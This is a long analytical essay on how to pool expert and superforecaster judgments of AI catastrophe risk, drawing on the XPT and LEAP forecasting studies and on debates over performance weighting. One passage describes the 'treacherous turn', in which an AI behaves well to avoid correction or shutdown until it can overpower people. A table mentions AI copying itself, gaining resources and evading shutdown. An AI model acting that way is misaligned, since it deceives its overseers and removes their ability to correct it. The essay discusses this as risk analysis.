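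Despite Keith's point, the share of experts who hold a view is still some evidence. If nearly everyone who had studied a theory rejected it independently, an outsider should take that seriously. But opinions about AI risk are often not independent, because people read the same few writers, and those who already fear a sudden jump are more likely to enter the field.

M. Granger Morgan, a specialist in engineering and public policy who had elicited climate scientists' judgments with Keith, addressed this question in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk based partly on that paper, he says it is generally better to show the range of judgments than to combine them. If the experts use very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgment.

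Morgan also warns against feeding combined judgments into a non-linear model, and many models of AI risk are non-linear because they multiply probabilities along a chain of steps. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and one expert gives each step a 10% chance while another gives each 90%. The experts' individual probabilities of catastrophe are then 1% and 81%, which average 41%. If the analyst averages the inputs first, each step gets 50% and the probability of catastrophe is 25%.

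In the *Risk Analysis* debate of 2015, Morgan disagreed with both sides. Bolger and Rowe objected to Cooke's weights but wrote that policymakers commonly need a single representation of an uncertain quantity. In *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, Morgan (2015) shared some of their doubts about seed questions but replied that policymakers want a single representation, rather than need one, because it makes their lives easier. He thought policymakers should face the disagreement and not hide behind "some mathematical procedure that masks important disagreements". His example was a survey of ocean scientists on whether warming will shut down the Atlantic's overturning circulation. Bolger and Rowe had conceded in a footnote that combining judgments may be wrong when the average represents no expert's view, or when they feed a very non-linear model. Those exceptions may cover most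 of the interesting cases in AI.

Morgan also thinks that the more an outcome depends on how people and societies behave, the more one should ask whether anyone has expertise in predicting it. Colson and Cooke accept this limit. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends partly on what companies, governments and criminals do, and experts' judgments about that part may be of little use, weighted or not. Engineers might still be able to say whether a given safeguard would work.

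### Reporting each school separately

Suppose a regulator is choosing between a rule that makes developers pause after a serious incident and one that makes them get approval before each large training run. The panel of 20 might report the following probabilities of catastrophe, which are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Members who expect gradual change (14) | Members who expect sudden change (6) | Plain average |
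| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new rules | 0.1% | 20% | 6.1% |
| Pause after a serious incident | 0.03% | 19% | 5.7% |
| Approval before training | 0.05% | 12% | 3.6% |

A regulator who saw only the last column would choose approval without learning that 14 of the 20 experts think the pause works better. The experts who expect gradual change think there will be time to learn from incidents, while those who expect sudden change think the first serious incident may be the last. The second group's preference decides the average because its figures are hundreds of times larger.

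With the separate columns, the regulator can work out what the choice depends on. Suppose approval is so costly that it is worth choosing only if it cuts the risk by at least one percentage point more than the pause does. That condition holds when

7q − 0.02(1 − q) ≥ 1,

or when the probability of sudden change is at least about 15%. The regulator then has to say publicly whether it believes that. Andy Stirling, who has long studied science advice, wants experts to resist pressure to simplify, partly so that decision-makers answer for their own decisions. Davis and Popper (2019), in *Confronting Model Uncertainty in Policy Analysis for Complex Systems*, likewise ask policymakers to demand analysis that covers disagreement about the model itself as well as about its inputs.

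A useful report would also give the spread within each school, its members' reasons and the observations that would change their minds. The experts can also help with q. Morgan describes work by John Evans and colleagues on the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde, in which health experts used probability trees to judge how likely each of several biological models was to be right. An AI panel could do the same by asking everyone, whatever their school, for the probability of sudden change and for the probability of catastrophe with and without it. This might show that two people who seem to disagree about catastrophe disagree only about how likely sudden change is.

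Someone still has to decide what the schools are. For example, grouping experts by method would hide trend extrapolators' disagreements about danger. Putting two theories in side-by-side columns also makes them look equally respectable, even if only one eccentric expert holds the second. For panels that try to reach agreement through discussion, Williams and colleagues describe a less heavy-handed approach that leaves the grouping to the experts. If the experts divide between two main hypotheses, they can split up and produce two distributions.

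### Weights nobody declares

People who favour performance weighting reply that a reader who sees ten curves will weight them by reputation anyway, and Burgman's workshops suggest that reputation is a poor guide. The regulator in the example also needs a value for q, and may take it from the most famous person on the panel.

This is a good objection to publishing ten curves without test results. It is weaker against a report that prints each expert's or school's test results beside the estimate, which would let readers use the record without having to accept a formula, though busy officials might ignore the scores. An analyst who needs one distribution as an input to a further calculation has to combine the experts' estimates or run the calculation once for each school.

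The other reply is that equal weighting lets whoever chooses the panel influence the result. In the example, replacing four of the six people who expect sudden change with four who expect gradual change lowers the average risk without new rules from 6.1% to 2.1%. It also shrinks approval's advantage over the pause from 2.1 to 0.7 percentage points, so the regulator would now reject approval. The decision changes only because the organisers invited different people, since no expert has changed their mind and no new evidence has arrived.

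Morgan's advice on choosing experts makes this worse for anyone who averages their answers. He says the aim is to cover all the major perspectives in a field, not to draw a representative sample. An organiser who follows him will deliberately invite members of small schools, so the panel will not even reflect how common each view is among experts. Such a panel is well suited to showing the range of opinion, but the average of its answers means very little.

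Experts with equal weights can still have very unequal influence, depending on the formula. With the original 20 members, the mean is 6.1% but the median is 0.1%, so the six who expect sudden change have no effect on the median. If five of the other 14 switched to their view, the median would jump to 20%. A geometric average of the experts' odds gives about 0.5%. Williams and colleagues avoid geometric averaging because a single expert who gives an outcome zero probability forces the group's answer to zero.

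Performance weighting reduces the influence organisers have through their choice of whom to invite, because adding people who fail the test does not change the combined figure. They still have some influence, because ten people who think alike and score equally well together get ten times the weight of one such person. Organisers could instead average within each school of thought and then weight the schools equally, which gives 10% in the example. But if they counted the theorists of sudden change as two schools, the figure would rise to 13%.

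## Whether near-term accuracy shows who is right about catastrophe

On the panel of 20, the average risk depends almost entirely on q, the probability that AI progress will be sudden. Seed questions help to estimate q only if the theories of sudden and gradual change predict different answers. Bayes's rule makes this exact. Once the true answers come in,

new odds of sudden change = old odds × P(answers if sudden) / P(answers if gradual).

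If both theories give the same probabilities for next year's benchmark scores, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between the theories stay the same, however many seed questions about those scores the organisers write.

Whether a catastrophe occurs is a poor seed question, because both sides expect the next few years to pass without one. Based on the XPT's median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2030, humanity's survival until then would favour the superforecasters over the AI experts by a likelihood ratio of only 1.0002.

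Seed questions might still help, because someone who forecasts benchmark scores well may have good general judgment that also applies to the question of catastrophe. But some of the people most worried about AI and some of the least worried agree that we can't use near-term records to rank anyone on that question.

### The same objection from opposite camps

Eliezer Yudkowsky and other theorists of sudden change expect trends to stay smooth until the break. An AI that is too weak to overpower people has a reason to behave well even if its goals conflict with theirs, because otherwise they would correct it or shut it down. It loses that reason once it is strong enough to win. Writers on AI risk call this a "treacherous turn". If these theorists are right, we should expect good behaviour and steady benchmark gains before a catastrophe as well as before a good outcome. Yudkowsky adds in *AGI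 Ruin* (2022) that engineers can't rely on trial and error, since the first serious failure of a sufficiently capable system could kill everyone. A trend extrapolator could therefore answer every seed question correctly for ten years and still fail to predict the catastrophe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who criticise inflated claims about AI, give a different reason in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a probability needs support from the frequency of similar past events or from a well-tested theory. Insurers have frequencies for car accidents, and astronomers have a theory of asteroid orbits, but nobody has either for extinction from AI. That leaves personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure forecasters' skill at judging such rare events.

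Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of unrelated disasters a 3% chance, another gives each 0.4%, and 0.4% is correct. It would typically take about 160 such questions for the record to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1. No panel on AI catastrophe will have close to that many.

Yudkowsky concludes that uneventful years should not reassure anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on the published probabilities of catastrophe. Their argument therefore counts as much against a pool that weights forecasters equally as against one that weights them by past performance.

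Sempere suggests in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that forecasters could learn the wrong lessons from short-term success. People who forecast next year's events learn that things usually change more slowly than they think, and expecting slow change may serve them badly over decades. He imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or other large catastrophe (per year, his arithmetic implies). On average it takes 50 years for one to happen, and until then forecasters who said roughly 0% have a better record than those who correctly said 2%.

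Such a world has a 55% chance of going 30 years without a catastrophe, so 30 years without one favour a forecast of zero over a forecast of 2% by less than two to one. An analyst who updated by exactly that much would do little harm. A method that ranks forecasters and drops those at the bottom does harm because it would place everyone who said 2% below everyone who said zero.

If a theory makes the same near-term predictions as its rival, though, its supporters can't cite the rival's failed predictions either. Sempere notes that the long debates over sudden change held in late 2021 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, did not lead to a string of $100,000 bets, although Yudkowsky did make one bet with the researcher Paul Christiano about a mathematics contest. Sempere calls this a disappointing position. Supporters of such a theory have to persuade others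 by argument alone, and listeners who can't assess the argument will naturally ask how reliable the person making it has been.

### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky has publicly put the chance that misaligned AI will kill everyone at close to 100%. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argues that people should be wary of deferring to that figure because Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technology is "at best fairly mixed" and he tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence. Garfinkel's examples include Yudkowsky's predictions that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that his own team could build artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human breadth, before 2010.

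These examples test how much confidence Yudkowsky places in long arguments about technologies nobody has built, but they don't test the theory of sudden change. His confidence in such arguments is close to what a panel would want to know about, and closer than skill at predicting benchmark scores, because the judge, the style of argument and the kind of outcome are similar to those in the target question.

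One reader objected to the title because it suggests an unbiased analysis of how far to defer to Yudkowsky, while the essay lists only his failures. Another replied that Yudkowsky had recognised the importance of AI early and so had done far better than most technology forecasters. Others complained that the examples were old. Garfinkel answers that old predictions are the ones with clear outcomes, and that it is hard to know how a new argument will hold up.

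Garfinkel also distinguishes whether Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight, two questions his critics tended to conflate. Someone can be the first to notice a danger and still be badly calibrated about it. One defender of the essay said Garfinkel was asking people not to give a view extra weight because Yudkowsky holds it, and was not telling them to disregard him. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

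The objection about selection is serious. A critic who picks the examples can make almost any prolific forecaster look bad, whereas a panel would put the same questions to everyone. But even if Garfinkel is right about Yudkowsky's record, that is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's near-certainty and only weak evidence about the true level of risk. A reader who sets his figure aside still has to choose among estimates ranging from well under 1% to 20% or more, from people whose records Garfinkel did not examine.

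### Forecasts over 25 years

The case for using seeds would be stronger if accuracy over one or two years carried over to accuracy over decades, but there is little evidence that it does. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, little can be learned from old long-range forecasts because forecasters rarely gave probabilities, usually had weak incentives to be accurate, and in most cases left no simple baseline for comparison. Philip Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitical or economic events ten years out, beyond the very obvious and some lucky hits. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance after five years.

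Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later tested longer forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked specialists and generalists about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 all the outcomes were known. One set of questions was about which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons, and another was about which borders would change. The team chose outcomes that change slowly but not too rarely, with 5% to 25% of cases changing over 25 years.

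Specialists forecast more accurately than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on borders, where expertise had given no advantage in short-range forecasts. This is some support for performance weighting, because it suggests that an advantage in five-year forecasts can help predict accuracy in 25-year forecasts when the questions are the same.

The team then rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. So, as the theorists of sudden change would expect, the ranking of forecasters depended partly on a catastrophe not happening.

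Sempere reports that the experts' 25-year forecasts had a Brier score of 0.07 and in effect calls this "not terrible". The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gave every country the same probability, equal to the true rate at which change occurred, would score between about 0.05 and 0.19, depending on that rate. Without knowing that rate, it's hard to tell whether 0.07 shows much skill.

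Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's faults, which include small samples, crude measures of expertise, a flawed probability scale and little time for forecasters to think. The outcomes also had precedents. Several countries had acquired nuclear weapons before 1988, so a specialist could learn what usually leads up to that, which nobody can do for extinction.

### Accuracy and risk estimates in the XPT

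The XPT allows a more direct check, because the same people answered near-term questions and estimated the risk of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into quarters by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and domain experts were also about equally accurate on the resolved questions.

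This has a simple consequence for a weighted pool. For any panel,

weighted average − plain average = ρ × c × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between the experts' weights and their risk estimates, σ is the standard deviation of those estimates, and c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by the average weight. If accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated among experts in general, the shift averages zero over many panels. But on a single panel of 20, ρ will typically be about 0.23 above or below zero by luck. The Classical Model then magnifies the luck, because giving all the weight to a few people makes c large.

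In the earlier panel of 20 experts, six expect sudden change and the plain average is 6.1%. Suppose four of the 20 pass the cut-off and share the weight equally, and that passing is unrelated to their views on catastrophe.

| Members who expect sudden change among the four who pass | Probability | Pooled risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 0.1% |
| One | 45% | 5.1% |
| Two or more | 34% | 10% or higher |

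A regulator could get a figure of 0.1% or 10% from the same panel without anyone changing their beliefs, and either figure would look more scientific than the plain average because it came from a test.

A correlation near zero shows only that accurate participants did not give systematically higher or lower estimates than inaccurate ones. It doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant. If accurate people understood the risk better, their estimates might be closer together, and a correlation would not reveal that.

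The test was also weak. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, and not all of them were about AI. Errors of measurement shrink a correlation according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real skill. If it were 0.3, a true correlation of −0.3 would appear as about −0.16. Chance alone produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction about 95% of the time with 169 people, so the institute could easily have missed a real relationship of that size.

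The risk estimates contain errors too. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed to a survey in which members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the effect was probably smaller for people who already had views on the subject or were used to probabilities. But even a much smaller effect would hide a modest correlation between near-term accuracy and risk estimates.

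The range of skill was narrow as well. The original superforecasters earned the label by finishing high in seasons of about nine months, with over 100 questions each (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). In the XPT, they competed against specialists who had volunteered for months of forecasting. The comparison left out much less skilled forecasters, such as members of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. If the correlation across a broad population were 0.4, it would fall to about 0.21 in a group with half the spread of skill.

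The narrow range matters less for the organisers of an AI panel, who would be choosing among the same sort of people. A relationship that appears only when the panel includes untrained members of the public would not help them decide between a superforecaster and an engineer.

Participants with better reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting other people's forecasts, did give lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not only AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This could reflect how common their views were rather than better judgment about risk. Someone who assumes that others think as she does will score well if her own view is common and badly if it is unusual. Karger and colleagues report that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk, as we would expect if they assumed others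 shared their views. Weights based on such scores would partly reward people for agreeing with the majority.

Karger and colleagues also found that those proponents gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of embarrassing feedback. A theorist of sudden change could reply that she expects nothing extreme in the short range, so her forecasts should look ordinary until the change comes. The tournament data fit both explanations. Either way, the proponents' near-term answers resemble everyone else's, so seed questions will not distinguish them from the sceptics.

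### Which answers by 2030 would change minds

Organisers could try to find better seeds by asking the two sides which near-term events would change their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and members of the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups read, argued and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

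The concerned group and the sceptics were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of that movement came from outside the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

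For each of more than 30 possible events, participants gave the probability that it would happen by 2030 and their estimate of catastrophe if it did. The researchers worked out what each estimate would be if it did not. The table shows the group medians for some of these events. (Since a median can come from a different person in each column, the figures in a row do not combine exactly.)

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
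| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
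| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. An agreed solution to alignment would almost end the concerned group's worry but would not change the median sceptic's view at all. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments about AI in general, so a theoretical solution made no difference to them.

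The best question the groups found for reducing their disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and a concerned participant who puts it at 22.9%. If the evaluators find these abilities, the gap grows from 22.7 to about 30 percentage points. If not, it shrinks to about 19. Allowing for how likely the two people think each result is, the researchers expect a gap of 21.48 points (a plain weighted average gives 21.7), about one point smaller than the original.

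Most of that reduction comes from the concerned participant becoming less worried if the evaluators find nothing alarming. The sceptics would become ten times more worried if the evaluators did find these abilities, but thought they were very unlikely to find them. Some concerned participants said the discovery would reassure them a little, because it would mean that someone was testing AI systems well enough to catch the problem by 2030.

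Typical seed questions were even less informative. Six of the events, including high economic growth and a US law requiring tests of AI systems before release, had no effect on the median person's estimate of catastrophe in either group. On the mathematics question, the sceptics thought it twice as likely as the concerned group did that AI would solve novel problems by 2030. If AI does so, a panel that used this question as a seed would give the sceptics more weight and lower its estimate of catastrophe, although neither group thought the event had much to do with the danger.

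In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview about these studies, Karger, the institute's research director, said this result saddened him most. He had hoped that different expectations for the next few years would explain the disagreement about 2100.

The finding has limits. There were only 22 participants, recruited because they disagreed, so the ranking of most questions is uncertain. They gave most questions about ten minutes each. They also considered one event at a time, whereas a panel would use 15 or more seeds, and several surprises together might move people much further than any one would. There is also a mathematical limit on how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts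 to a 0.1% risk.

Events after 2030 may test more of the disagreement than the questions for 2030 could. Both groups thought AI very likely to exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100 (median 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics). They also gave similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, at 40% and 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, and if the concerned group is right, events should noticeably surprise the sceptics long before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far to trust a group about 2100 if it proves right about 2030.

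One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that the sceptics' records should already count for a great deal. He wrote that if a long argument fails to persuade clever people chosen for their accuracy, that is a strong sign the argument isn't good enough, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another reader had already argued, in effect, that the concerned group has to rely on long arguments because it is predicting a departure from history. The first reader has a point about confidence, since anyone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% should be troubled that so many careful people remain near 0.1%. But the superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions where history was a good guide, so those records don't show how well they recognise the exceptions.

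Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools negotiate "reputational bets", in which each side commits in advance to how much it will change its view if a given event occurs. The answers in the table could serve as a rough first set. For example, the median sceptic has already said that the risk should rise to 1% if evaluators report by 2030 that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. Holding people to such statements would test the disputed belief itself against near-term events, on terms its holders had accepted, without assuming that skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to catastrophe.

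## Generalist forecasters and domain experts on resolved AI questions

Someone organising a weighted AI panel today could guess which group would get more weight by checking which has done better on resolved questions. The XPT is a good place to start because its participants made their forecasts in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out.

Superforecasters and domain experts nearly tied across all 38 resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. That is roughly the gap between an average participant and one who beats 57% of the field. The median of everyone's forecasts beat a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, so combining forecasts helped over five times as much as choosing the better group would have.

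### The XPT's AI questions

The experts did better on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
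| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought all four outcomes unlikely, but the experts gave them about two and a half times as much probability.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate. Part of the experts'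 lead on AI may therefore come from specialists' optimism about their own subject rather than from knowing more about it.

Questions that resolve early also tend to favour people who expect speed. A question about the year in which AI will win a gold medal can resolve in 2025 only if AI wins by then. If it had not won, the superforecasters would have got no credit yet for their caution, because the question would still be open. (Questions about a benchmark score on a fixed date don't have this problem.)

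One of the XPT's questions for 2030, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, is similarly lopsided. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The likelihood ratio will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one if he doesn't.

### LEAP's forecasts against events

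*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger panel, LEAP, that the institute now runs. LEAP has surveyed 339 experts since June 2025, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

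The institute appears not to have published accuracy scores for LEAP's groups yet. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared some of the forecasts with what happened. His article *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less.

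His comparison uses two benchmarks. FrontierMath contains problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro contains hard programming problems. It also uses METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete. METR estimates how long each task would take a human expert and then finds the length at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time. A system with a three-hour horizon therefore completes about four in five of the tasks that take an expert three hours. (The AI itself may finish much sooner.)

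| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Median expert: 75% by 2030; median member of the public: 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | For the end of 2026, experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
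| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI passed the median expert's forecast for FrontierMath more than three years early. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or higher for 2030.

The programming forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* went out of date even faster. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had forecast for five years later. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A commenter on the post pointed out that this score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump in ability may be smaller than the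 percentages suggest. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15.

These figures show that nearly everyone's forecasts were too slow, but they are weaker evidence for Todd's ranking of the groups. Superforecasters' revenue forecast was too low, but the figure doesn't show whether experts did any better, and the two groups' time horizon forecasts differ by six minutes. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had been more bullish than most of the panel. He does acknowledge that his median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He also says that he and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now.

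### Superforecasters overtake the experts

In 2022, experts expected faster AI progress than superforecasters did, but by spring 2026 the order had reversed on some important questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a LEAP survey from that April and May. The median superforecaster gave 2028 as the year when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the median member of the public. For artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, the median year was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

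METR's record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Reaching eight hours from there would take less than one and a half doublings. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 was on track. If he is right, AI will probably reach eight hours well before 2030, and the superforecasters will have been closer.

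The superforecasters also changed their minds more than the experts did. LEAP asked the same people in 2025 and again in 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups shrank by about half in nine months. A panel that based its weights on 2022 forecasts would score superforecasters on views that many of them no longer hold.

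The ranking was also different in the forecasting contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, organised in 2021 and 2022. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, but experts underestimated it even more. Yet in the XPT, which took place between Steinhardt's first contest and the results of his second, the experts did better than the forecasters on MATH and MMLU, the same benchmarks he had used in 2021.

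Recruitment may explain the difference. The XPT recruited many of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk. These experts probably followed AI's progress closely and already expected a lot from it, while a typical machine-learning academic may not have. If so, the XPT's result is better evidence about that kind of volunteer than about AI experts in general.

### An error that everyone shared

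Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated how much large language models would help people do harm with biological weapons. Both groups made their forecasts in *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study the Forecasting Research Institute released in July 2025.

Epoch AI found a similar mistake in a separate survey by the AI Digest, in which 421 people who follow AI closely made forecasts for 2025. OpenAI rates its models' ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that this rating would rise from medium to high, which it did. Under OpenAI's rules, one way for a model to be rated high is to give meaningfully better help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents had doubted that models would manage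 this, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 did.

Performance weighting can't correct a mistake like this. A weighted average always lies between the panel's lowest and highest estimates, so if every member underestimates uplift, the average will also be too low. Underestimating uplift matters more than an error about mathematics benchmarks, because uplift is one way AI could contribute to a catastrophe.

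### Why generalists might lag on AI

Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. This works well for elections and border disputes, which have many precedents. For AI in 2022, the obvious precedents were decades of bold promises that went largely unfulfilled. A generalist who knew the subject mainly from the news had good reason to treat the latest progress as more hype.

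Base rates also encourage people to expect an unusually fast trend to slow down. Todd says this was a large part of his error. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to the older pace, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. He writes that going from 2% to 4% on a logarithmic curve is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like going from 10% to 12%.

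The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when the AI Digest's survey opened and about 40% at the end of 2025. Expressed as odds, the score rose from 0.020 to 0.67, a factor of about 33. Another rise by the same factor would bring the odds to about 22 to one, or a score of 96%, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% in September.

The result of that rule depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 model raised the record to 24% soon after the survey opened. Starting from 24%, the odds only doubled by the end of 2025, and doubling them again gives 58% for the end of 2026. So a careful person could have extrapolated the trend and still been far too low.

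Another possible explanation is lack of contact with AI systems. People who use the newest models every day notice what has improved, while others may judge by weaknesses the models no longer have. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, gives an example from his own work in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In 2025 he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, which he still thinks was probably true. He also suspected they might be the wrong tool for forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He had changed his mind about that second point by August 2026, when AI agents held five of the top ten places in a leading forecasting tournament.

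The evidence for this explanation is mixed. If working with AI made a big difference, LEAP's computer scientists should have forecast differently from its economists and policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between these subgroups, and these were rarely statistically significant. Alexander (2026) also reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best AI forecasting systems have underestimated AI progress. These systems can take in far more material about AI than any human generalist, so ignorance of the field can't fully explain the underestimates.

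Paying close attention to AI's progress may matter more than being an established expert. The AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents through social media and a newsletter about AI. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their median forecast was also nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research, but it was 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on a programming test.

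These people were unusually likely to expect rapid progress, so a year of fast progress might have made them look more accurate than they were. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner (the difference was not statistically significant), so the group's success did not come just from always guessing high. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, so following the benchmarks closely evidently did not enable them to predict how fast revenue would grow.

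### One surprise or many

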